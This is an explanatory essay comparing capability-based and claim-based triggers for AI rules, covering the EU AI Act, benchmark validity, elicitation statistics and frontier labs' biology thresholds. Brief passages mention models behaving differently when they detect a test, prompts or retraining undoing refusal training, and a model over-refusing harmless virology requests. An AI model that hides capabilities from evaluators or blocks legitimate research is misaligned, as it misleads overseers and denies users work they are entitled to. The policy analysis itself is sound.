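# Should AI rules target what systems can demonstrably do or what is claimed for them?

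## Two targets for a rule, and what each one misses

Laws and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) have to specify which systems they cover. They can do so by a system's *capability*, meaning what it can reliably do under stated conditions, or by the *claim* made for it, meaning whatever its maker or user states or implies about what it does or is for. Rules on the most powerful general-purpose models tend to use capability. The European Union's rules on software that recognises emotions or detects lies start from the use that somebody claims for it. For many products the choice makes little difference, because the product does roughly what the seller says and nothing else of consequence. It matters when a system can't do what is claimed for it, or can do something significant that nobody has claimed.

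First Horizon Bank uses call-centre software from Cisco that checks agents' behaviour for signs of stress. According to the technology news site TechSpot, when an agent seems stressed, the system plays a video montage of the agent's family set to calming music. Another vendor, Nemesysco, sells a voice analysis product for call centres that it says "reveals and measures the genuine emotions of a speaker". The trade site My TechDecisions reported that the software sets a baseline for each employee, then monitors changes in stress, frustration, fatigue, motivation and enthusiasm. None of this is a test result, and an employer could use such a tool for years without learning whether its stress score is related to stress.

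A general-purpose model, such as those behind today's chatbots, presents the opposite problem. Its developers train it on very broad data with no particular task in mind, and it ends up able to do many things nobody planned. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, note the concern that such models could make it easier to get the knowledge needed for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, by drawing together large bodies of literature and proposing new ideas. An attack would still depend on what people can do in the real world. No developer advertises help with weapons, so a regulator who read only the sales material would not learn of this risk.

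### Trigger, duty and proof

A rule's *trigger* is the fact about a system that brings it under the rule. Its *duty* is what somebody must then do or stop doing. The rule also has to settle, explicitly or by default, who must prove what to whom. People who want to "regulate capabilities" or "regulate uses" often have only one of these parts in mind, but the parts of a single rule can have different targets.

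The EU's AI Act uses both targets in its rules for high-risk systems. Whether a system is covered depends mostly on its *intended purpose*, the use its maker claims for it. Recruitment software, for example, is high-risk because its maker offers it for recruitment. Once a system is covered, the requirements concern its performance. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and is usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes the high-risk requirements as a response to bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and poor robustness, among other risks. Responsibility for proof falls first on the maker, who must draw up technical documentation demonstrating that the system complies.

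The Act's ban on emotion recognition at work also starts from what a system is for, but the only duty is to abstain, so nobody has to show whether the system can read emotions. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have selected models by the computing power and money used to train them. Capability would have mattered only at the next step, when developers, as Wang and colleagues recount, would have had to assess whether a model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm" before releasing it.

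Who has to prove what can matter as much as what triggers the rule. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), so the authorities do not first have to show that the model has a dangerous ability. The burden on makers is much lighter for some of the uses the Act lists as high-risk. A maker who judges that a listed product poses no significant risk of harm has to write down that assessment before selling the product and show it to the authorities on request.

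### Four cases

Claim and capability vary independently, so for any particular ability there are four possibilities.

| Case | Example | Rule with a capability trigger | Rule with a claim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed and real | Face-matching software that a company sells for passport checks and that matches faces reliably | Covers it | Covers it |
| Claimed, not real | A call-centre "stress detector" that detects no stress | Misses it | Covers it |
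| Real, unclaimed | A general-purpose model that could help with a weapon, about which its developer's advertising is silent | Covers it, provided somebody finds the ability | Misses it |
| Neither | A spelling checker, as regards reading emotions | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |

Each row classifies a system on one ability. The same general-purpose model may belong in the top row for writing code, the "real, unclaimed" row for advice on pathogens, and the "claimed, not real" row once a reseller promises that it can spot dishonest job applicants.

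Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, identifies the blind spot of capability triggers in legal definitions of AI. Many of these definitions depend on a system's ability to achieve its goals. Read literally, they would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians, which is presumably the kind most in need of regulation. Similarly, if a rule covered only systems that can detect stress, the best defence for the stress detector's vendor would be to show that the product does not work.

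An ability that is claimed for a system but that the system lacks, a *pseudo-capability*, can still harm people, because the system produces scores and flags that organisations act on. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) opens with Michigan's MIDAS algorithm, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One man it flagged had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Raji, Kumar and colleagues complain that scholars and policymakers tend to discuss the dangers of AI as though deployed systems worked. They go rather far when they also dismiss the fear of humans losing control of highly intelligent systems as extremely premature, and they wrote before the current generation of general-purpose models. But their point about deployed products doesn't depend on that dismissal.

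A developer can avoid a rule triggered by claims by not making any. Developers of general-purpose models may do this without meaning to evade the rule. Wang and colleagues observe that engineers build a task-specific system around a known task, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model often cannot foresee its uses. The developer may therefore have no honest statement of purpose to give, or only one so broad ("a helpful assistant") that a rule could not use it to distinguish between systems.

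This is why early proposals for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, targeted capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) recommended covering only models for which there is good reason to believe they have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", and wanted developers to know before they built a model whether the rules would apply. It is hard to do both. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn what a model can do only after its training, or even after its release, so governments have used training compute as a stand-in. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and the United States set one at 10²⁶ in an executive order that it has since revoked. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats such thresholds as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what a regulator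 can measure. *Beyond Training* (2026) objects that these thresholds ignore the computation a model uses while it is running, which can also raise its abilities. The table therefore includes the proviso that a capability trigger reaches an unclaimed ability only if someone looks for it or the stand-in happens to track it.

Both triggers can cover too much as well as too little. Schuett's example for capability is physical interaction with the world, since a rule based on that ability would cover vending machines as well as industrial robots. Schuett concludes that neither capability nor application is enough alone and recommends definitions that combine several elements. Wang and colleagues want regulators to target applications and consequences. They would use technical properties of the model only as a last resort, when rules on use are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible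 and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of such a rule outweigh its harms. Help with weapons from a general-purpose model looks like a strong candidate for that exception. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears and depends on how many risks meet those conditions.

The EU now uses both triggers in a single prohibition. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). A company may not put a system on the market if generating this material is its intended purpose, or if the system's design, training, capabilities or other features make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the company has not built in adequate safeguards. An image generator marketed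 only for harmless uses can therefore still fall under the ban. The European Parliament and Council added that the prohibition should not stop companies from developing the technical capability to generate images, which means that capability counts against a company only when adequate safeguards are missing.

Even this double trigger does not clearly cover the "claimed, not real" row. The ban applies to a system "that generates or manipulates" the material, so an app that promised to undress people but produced only smudges would probably escape it. The older ban on emotion recognition at work is worded differently. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) quotes it as covering "AI systems to infer emotions", which describes an aim and seems to include a tool that fails to achieve it. The difference makes some sense, because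 a nudification app that does not work injures few people, while an employer still receives scores from an emotion detector that does not work.

### Who makes the claim

EU law names the two parties that matter here. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system in its own work, as an employer or a police force might. In the opening example, Cisco is the provider and First Horizon Bank is the deployer.

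Most claims begin with providers, who write the instructions and the brochures. Deployers repeat them to staff or the public and, more importantly, act on them. A Hungarian bank was held responsible for how it used its software's guesses about customers' emotions, whoever had first vouched for them. SCL's *Hungarian data protection authority issues EUR 650,000 fine over data processing* describes how the software went through new recordings of customer service calls every night, picked out keywords and guessed each caller's emotional state. It then ranked customers by likely dissatisfaction in a list that the bank kept for 45 days. The national authority found serious infringements of data protection law. It fined the bank about €650,000 and ordered it to stop processing callers' emotional states, according to *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence*,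 a notice that the European Data Protection Board republished.

Whether a rule applies can also depend on how a deployer uses a system. The ban on emotion recognition at work covers employers who use such systems as well as the firms that sell them, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains. But it protects only workers, not customers. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives the example of a call centre, where the ban applies to tracking employees' emotions by voice but not callers', even if the software is identical.

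Deployers sometimes claim a new purpose for a system. For example, an employer might use a general chatbot to judge whether applicants are telling the truth, though the provider never offered it for that. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk legally becomes its provider. The original provider loses that role but must still supply documents and technical access. That duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, so a disclaimer can have legal effects just as a claim can.

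Capability rules tend to apply to AI *models* and claim rules to AI *systems*, but the boundary between the two is unclear. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents and found no clear and consistent distinction. They propose that a model is the trained parameters and architecture, and a system is the model plus other components, including an interface. In one of their cases, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the developers and not to the underlying model, because components they had added drew out the behaviour. In a long supply chain, an unclear boundary between model and system can lead companies to blame each other.

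### The AI Act's layers and four test cases

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and has three layers relevant to this question. The first prohibits certain practices. The second covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet the requirements; Annex III lists sensitive uses, and Annex I lists product laws under which AI safety components count as high-risk. The third covers general-purpose models, with extra obligations for those that pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and enforcement of both began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, because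 technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The bans and the model rules therefore bind companies now, but the high-risk requirements, under which a claim triggers a duty to perform, do not yet apply.

Four kinds of system are useful for testing the two targets. People who argue for capability triggers usually cite frontier models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each adopted frameworks with *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards apply. Emotion recognition software is claimed to infer what people feel from their faces, voices or other bodily signals, and EU law treats it differently depending on where and on whom it is used. Lie detection software is similarly claimed to infer honesty, often in settings such as police interviews and border checks where the person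 being examined can hardly refuse. Predictive policing tools forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it, and police forces decide what to do with the forecast.

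## What it takes to show that an AI system has a capability

A rule with a capability trigger has to define "reliably" and "under stated conditions" by specifying how often the system must succeed, on which tasks, with what instructions and with what help. These choices can change whether the same system is found to have the capability, so a company that wants to pass or fail a test has good reason to care about them.

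### Two definitions

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old idea from the philosophy of human abilities. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". The full version requires some set of background conditions (the prompt, the settings, the surrounding software) under which, across a range of tasks, the model's output is correct whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was aimed at the task.

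Harding and Sharadin judge whether a model "tried" to do a task by how its output changes when the input does, so the word doesn't imply that the model has intentions. Suppose a user asks for 23 + 34 and the model prints 57. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. If the user had first told the model to print 57 whatever the question, the answer would still be correct, but it would stay at 57 when the numbers changed. The correct answer would then be no evidence that the model can add.

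A tester who follows this account writes many tasks, runs them under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs in which the model was doing something else, and counts successes among the rest. A high success rate under any one set of conditions shows that the model has the capability, although Harding and Sharadin advise caution when the tester has discarded most of the outputs.

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who study how to transfer skills from one language model to another, give a definition that would be easier to write into a rule. A model M has a capability if

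average of m(M; q, p) over tasks q and prompts p ≥ τ

where m is a score, the tasks and prompts come from stated ranges, and τ is a stated level. The result must also survive small changes of wording.

The two definitions can give different results. A model might succeed 90% of the time with one prompt and 10% of the time with each of nine others. Its average is 18%, so with τ at 50% it lacks the capability under the formula. Harding and Sharadin would say it has the capability, because one good set of conditions is enough. The average is more useful for a product whose customers will type whatever occurs to them, but the best prompt matters more for help with a weapon, since a determined person can search for that prompt and pass it on. The formula can give either result depending on which prompts are included in the range, so a rule that uses it has to specify the prompts.

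It also has to specify how reliably the model must succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two cut-offs for a model's chance of solving a task. Below the lower one, which is close to zero, success is effectively impossible. Above the higher one, the model has a stable capability and is not merely making "lucky guesses". Many tasks fall between the two. A regulator should set the higher cut-off according to the harm, and Harding and Sharadin accept that for an ability such as producing hate speech, success in even one situation may be a concern.

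### Luck, tools and further training

Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every word fragment at random. It could by chance produce any answer a good chatbot gives. It would still have no ability under either definition, because the success would not recur.

Memorised answers are harder to exclude. A model trained on the test questions can score perfectly every time, and it would satisfy the formula if the stated range of tasks were just that published test. Small changes of wording might not reveal the memorisation. Harding and Sharadin propose asking new questions on which memory and skill would produce different answers. They cite a finding that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect problems. They also cite a finding that BERT, an older language model, did well on a test of logical inference by using crude rules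 of thumb, such as checking how many words two sentences shared.

Some skills appear only when a model has tools. Harding and Sharadin treat everything outside the trained model as background conditions, so a skill that depends on a calculator still counts as the model's, because some conditions bring it out. They make an exception for elaborate surrounding software, which they think can amount to a new model. The formula covers only tasks and prompts, so whoever applies it must say whether M includes the calculator. Testers face this problem in practice. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator for the set's school mathematics problems, so that slips in arithmetic would not obscure its reasoning. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, would rather have the test itself handle the arithmetic, because otherwise scores depend on each tester's set-up.

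Harding and Sharadin hold that a skill that needs further training belongs to the new model that the training produces. They add that needing very little training is indirect evidence that the original model already had the skill. Balasubramanian and colleagues similarly separate *latent* capabilities, which prompting or adjusting the model's internal activity can bring out, from *absent* ones, which require training. In one experiment, the small model Qwen1.5-7B solved 8.0% of the problems in a mathematics test. When they shifted its internal activity in a direction extracted from a larger model, it solved 20.1% without further training, slightly more than the 18.2% solved by the version that its developers had trained to follow instructions.

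Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a model that appeared unable to solve problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, failing all of them even with 128 tries at each. After training aimed at its particular weaknesses, it solved 26.67% of them within 128 tries. A rule about models that anyone can download and retrain would need to cover such skills. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how hard a skill is to bring out by the computing power that retraining takes. A regulator could turn that measure into a limit by counting any skill that appears with less than a stated amount of computing power.

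### Models, systems, scores and usefulness

Harding and Sharadin also consider a chatbot with a content filter that blocks every harmful output before the user sees it. The system can't produce the harmful material, but the model inside it still can. In their view, training a model to refuse has a similar effect, since it mostly changes whether the model attempts a harmful task, and clever prompts or a little retraining can reverse it. A test of the public chatbot may therefore miss what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model, while a test of the bare model may exaggerate what an ordinary customer can get from the chatbot.

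A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a method of marking. Li, Yuan and Xu treat a benchmark score as the joint result of the questions, the prompt, the way the model generates text, the marking rule and the model itself, plus noise. After a round of extra training, their own model's score on a set of reasoning tasks fell by almost half, to 25.14. The model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing, because a fault in the training had removed its cue to stop. When they repaired the fault, the score rose to 66.44 with the same training data, so the low score had not reflected a loss of reasoning ability.

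In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) criticizes researchers for often reporting scores as though they were capabilities. Policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics, and its score on any one mathematics test is only partial evidence. Combining many tests should give a better estimate, but Kearns finds that the usual statistical methods for combining them tend to measure the model's size instead of distinct abilities, and proposes a method that separates the two. Scores also stop being informative once most models get nearly everything right, though *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that transcripts of the models' work can still provide information about their ability.

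Even a genuine capability may be of limited use in practice. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source software reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems with automatic grading. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, because some were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. They also accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had in fact adopted. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate for the AI-written changes was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

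The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and better prompting might have solved many of the problems, so METR does not conclude that they were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard. The study does show that an automatic score was a poor guide to how much finished work a project would get from those agents, which is what a buyer would want to know.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

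*Construct validity* is how well a test or output measures what people take it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things like personality, which nobody can observe directly.

Computer programs are about as easy to check as anything an AI system produces. If a model writes a program to sort a list of names, a tester can run it and see whether the names come out in order. But the test itself can be faulty. It might require a format the instructions never mentioned, or use lists too short to expose a mistake. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that between 5% and 10% of the problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified were faulty. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* suggests this was too low. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems that models most often failed, and found that the tests rejected working code in at least 59.4% of them. Those problems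 alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests fail correct programs over details that the instructions left out, and others pass programs that do only part of the job. Engineers could at least find these faults by reading the code and running it again.

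Nobody can measure a call-centre worker's stress directly, so anyone testing a stress detector has to choose a stand-in, such as the worker's own report, an observer's judgement of the recording, or heart rate. If the software agrees with observers nine times out of ten, it can predict what observers will say. That doesn't establish that it can detect stress, because observers may not be able to hear stress in a recording. Researchers similarly dispute how well facial expressions reveal emotions.

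A tester can use several kinds of evidence to show that software detects stress in a voice. The software's score should rise and fall with other measures of stress, and it should not just reflect the speaker's accent or loudness. It should work on real calls as well as on actors in a studio, and it should help predict something that stress affects, such as sick leave. A product that passes all these checks deserves some confidence, though less than a sorting program that has sorted a thousand lists. Improving the software won't help if the state it is meant to detect leaves no trace in the voice.

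Recent reviews suggest that developers of AI benchmarks often neglect such evidence. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the papers, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers conference papers, so it may miss tests that AI companies release on their own, and companies rely on their own tests when they apply capability thresholds.

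In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 individual tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7%. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety. Removing the faulty tasks raised average scores on two popular coding benchmarks by nearly 10%.

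The overall figure is only rough. On three benchmarks whose faults people had already listed, between 41% and 58% of the agent's findings closely matched a listed fault, though the lists were not always complete and some of the other findings were real. The differences between subjects are easier to believe, because a mathematics problem usually has a single answer, while safety tests often rely on another model's judgement. These differences are a problem for capability triggers, which depend heavily on safety tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, reports that a review under the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks, including gaming. It advises against basing policy decisions on benchmark results alone.

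### Why failure proves less than success

Even with a sound test, it is easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions. A tester who finds such conditions and rules out memorised answers has therefore shown the capability, but failing to find them shows only that the conditions tried so far do not work.

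*Elicitation* is testers' effort to get the best performance they can from a system. They may rewrite the prompt, add worked examples, supply tools, allow more attempts or retrain the model slightly. If they do little of this, they may underestimate what the model can do.

A model can fail a test of one capability because it lacks another. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, broke complex image and video tasks into steps and gave the models the correct answers to the earlier steps. On reasoning tasks, this removed 54% of the errors and raised accuracy from 0.41 to 0.72. In many cases the models could reason well enough but had misread the picture. On spatial and temporal tasks, between 72% and 75% of the errors remained, which points to a real weakness in those areas. The original scores could not distinguish between these two causes of failure. A user who supplied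 the missing step would also get better results from the model than its original score suggested.

Small numbers of attempts add a separate uncertainty. Suppose a model fails at a task in 50 independent tries. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

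The model might still succeed about 6% of the time. At that rate, 12 tries would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1%, the tester would need 299 failures in a row, and to reach 0.1%, almost 3,000. When every try fails, dividing three by the number of tries gives a quick approximation of this limit.

The same arithmetic works for successes. If the model had succeeded 50 times out of 50, the tester could be 95% confident that its true rate was at least 94%. Successes still show more than failures, because a 94% rate under one set of conditions is enough to show a capability, while a rate below 6% doesn't rule out a higher rate under other conditions. The model that Li, Yuan and Xu tested had failed 128 times on each competition problem, which limits its success rate on any one of them to about 2.3%. But that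 limit applied only to the model before they trained it further, and after the training the model exceeded it.

The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent. If the model fails all 50 because the marking program can't read its answers, the tester in effect has only one observation. It helps to vary the tasks and prompts and to read some of the failed answers.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. This further weakens a negative result, because the model may have failed at a task it could do but did not attempt. Harding and Sharadin would discard such outputs, if the tester could recognise them, and the 6% limit would no longer apply to the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer's statement that a model lacks a dangerous ability is best read as a report that certain people, using certain methods, did not find it.

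Failing a test does not prove that a system lacks a capability, and sellers of doubtful products can exploit this. When a lie detector fails a trial, its vendor can always reply that the testers used the wrong questions, microphone or settings. A regulator cannot try every combination, so it is more practical to make the vendor name the conditions under which the product works and then test it under those conditions.

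### What a regulator could ask for

A *demonstrated capability* is one backed by test evidence that others can check. The least demanding way to demonstrate one is to publish a test. The company would state the tasks, prompts, tools, number of tries, marking rule and pass level before running the test, then release the results, including the failures. Outsiders could then judge whether the test matches the claim. A drawback of publishing is that models may later train on the questions, and Bean and colleagues recommend holding some back. For weapons-related tasks, the company would have to show the details to the regulator in confidence.

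In independent replication, people with no stake in the result run the test again. They may catch errors like the missing cue to stop. When the original result was negative, they should also be free to try harder, with their own prompts and tools, because repeating weak elicitation will only repeat the failure. To do this, they need good access. Harding and Sharadin complain that undisclosed software around commercial models seriously hinders outside evaluation.

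Auditors can also make mistakes. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own checks of five safety benchmarks on two models. They identified five kinds of technical failure that could produce a false conclusion without showing in the reported numbers. None of their results was strong enough to count as confirmation under a six-point standard. The case study was small, but it is a good reason for regulators to ask for code and raw outputs as well as final scores.

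A field trial measures what happens when people use the system for its real purpose, ideally against a similar group who work without it. METR's review by maintainers was partly a field trial, although the agents could not respond to comments as a human programmer would. For a dangerous ability, the trial might have novices attempt laboratory biology, some with a model's help and some without. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the company may have replaced the model before the results are published.

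A trial can show that using an AI system helps without showing that the system can do what is claimed. If sick leave falls after an employer installs a stress detector, the software may have detected stress, or staff may have benefited from extra breaks that managers gave them because of meaningless scores. To distinguish between these explanations, the trial would need a comparison group that received breaks at random.

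## Frontier models and rules triggered by capability

A developer's account of what its model is for is of little help to a legislator worried about biological weapons. The EU's AI Act disregards such statements when it defines a general-purpose model. As Wang and colleagues quote it, the definition covers models that can competently do a wide range of tasks "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Such a model would still be covered if a company sold it purely as a coding assistant.

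A rule triggered by a developer's claims would also discourage candour. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes long reports on how far each new model could help somebody make a weapon. If such reports brought a model under a rule, a company could escape the rule by testing or publishing less.

### From a named ability to a safeguard

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds. Each company defines a level of a dangerous ability, tests new models for that ability, judges whether they have reached the level, and applies stronger safeguards to those that have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal version as a pair of thresholds, where a measure of the safeguards' strength must reach a stated level when a measure of risk reaches a matching one.

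The companies' frameworks cover many of the same abilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It rates a model "High" if the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called "critical capability levels", including for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, has thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and for automated research.

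When developers test a model, they usually want to know what it could do without its safeguards, since a thief or a clever user might remove them. Anthropic therefore runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version. Google DeepMind also sets alert levels below its thresholds, so that a warning comes before a model reaches the dangerous level. As in any capability test, the results depend partly on how hard the testers try to draw out the ability.

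People then have to interpret the results. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic made the opposite choice on a different risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model's score on a simulated influence campaign fell within the range associated with a manipulation threshold. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and the targets were simulated people. Both decisions are defensible, but an outsider could not have predicted either from the scores.

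People can also dispute whether a numerical threshold has been met. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met if AI appears to have doubled the rate of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that its latest model had not triggered this threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that the evaluation group METR had just estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing, since Anthropic distinguishes the rate of progress from researchers' productivity, METR's estimate is uncomfortably close to the threshold of 2.

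### The two biology thresholds in use

Anthropic's lower biology threshold, CB-1, concerns known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. With only the best AI models of 2023, this team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to design and deploy a weapon capable of causing an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model meets the threshold if the team could use it to do this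 without the specialist. The fixed 2023 baseline is sensible because a model compared only with its immediate predecessor will nearly always look like a small step.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as past the known-weapons threshold but short of the novel-weapons one. This judgement rests largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. The judgement of Opus 5.5 is therefore uncertain too, since three weeks earlier Anthropic had described its judgement of Mythos 5.1 as held "with some uncertainty".

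Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In the exercise whose results Mowshowitz quotes, participants used the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

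But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited only superficially relevant literature and overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the novel-weapons threshold. The feasibility scores seem the better evidence for this question, since a team can save weeks of reading and still end up with a plan that would fail. Participants' opinions about what they could have done alone are weaker evidence than a comparison with teams who worked alone.

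Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that nobody has said what higher number would have changed it, and he doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Anthropic concedes part of this in its policy, writing that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. A legislator who copied the novel-weapons threshold into law would define the capability without specifying how to test for it.

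The definition has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic replaced this with the wording about substituting for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification, and it may have been one, but a model that sped up such a team without replacing the specialist could plausibly have met the old wording and would not meet the new one. MCNAIR pointed out in an outside review that the decision on Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on labour-intensive tests with human participants. Such tests are hard to repeat properly for every release, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within about ten weeks.

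Once a model passes the known-weapons threshold, Anthropic commits to keeping at least the protections it calls ASL-3. These include *classifiers* (filters that detect and block dangerous exchanges), exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that this commitment holds whatever Anthropic's competitors do. Once a model passes the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses, study the most worrying routes to an attack, and share its findings with policymakers.

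Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with "expanded biological safeguards" even though it judged the model to be below the higher threshold. It also sells one model under two names, Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for access to Mythos. Although a capability threshold led to this arrangement, how much of the model's capability a customer can use depends partly on who the customer is and what they say they want it for.

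These safeguards can block harmless requests from people with no interest in weapons. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests to reduce false alarms. Fable 5 still refused work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where harmless and harmful research look alike.

### A laboratory trial with novices

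Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested something close to the known-weapons threshold in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet. Participants attempted five tasks that together represented producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The preregistered main outcome was whether a participant completed the core set of tasks.

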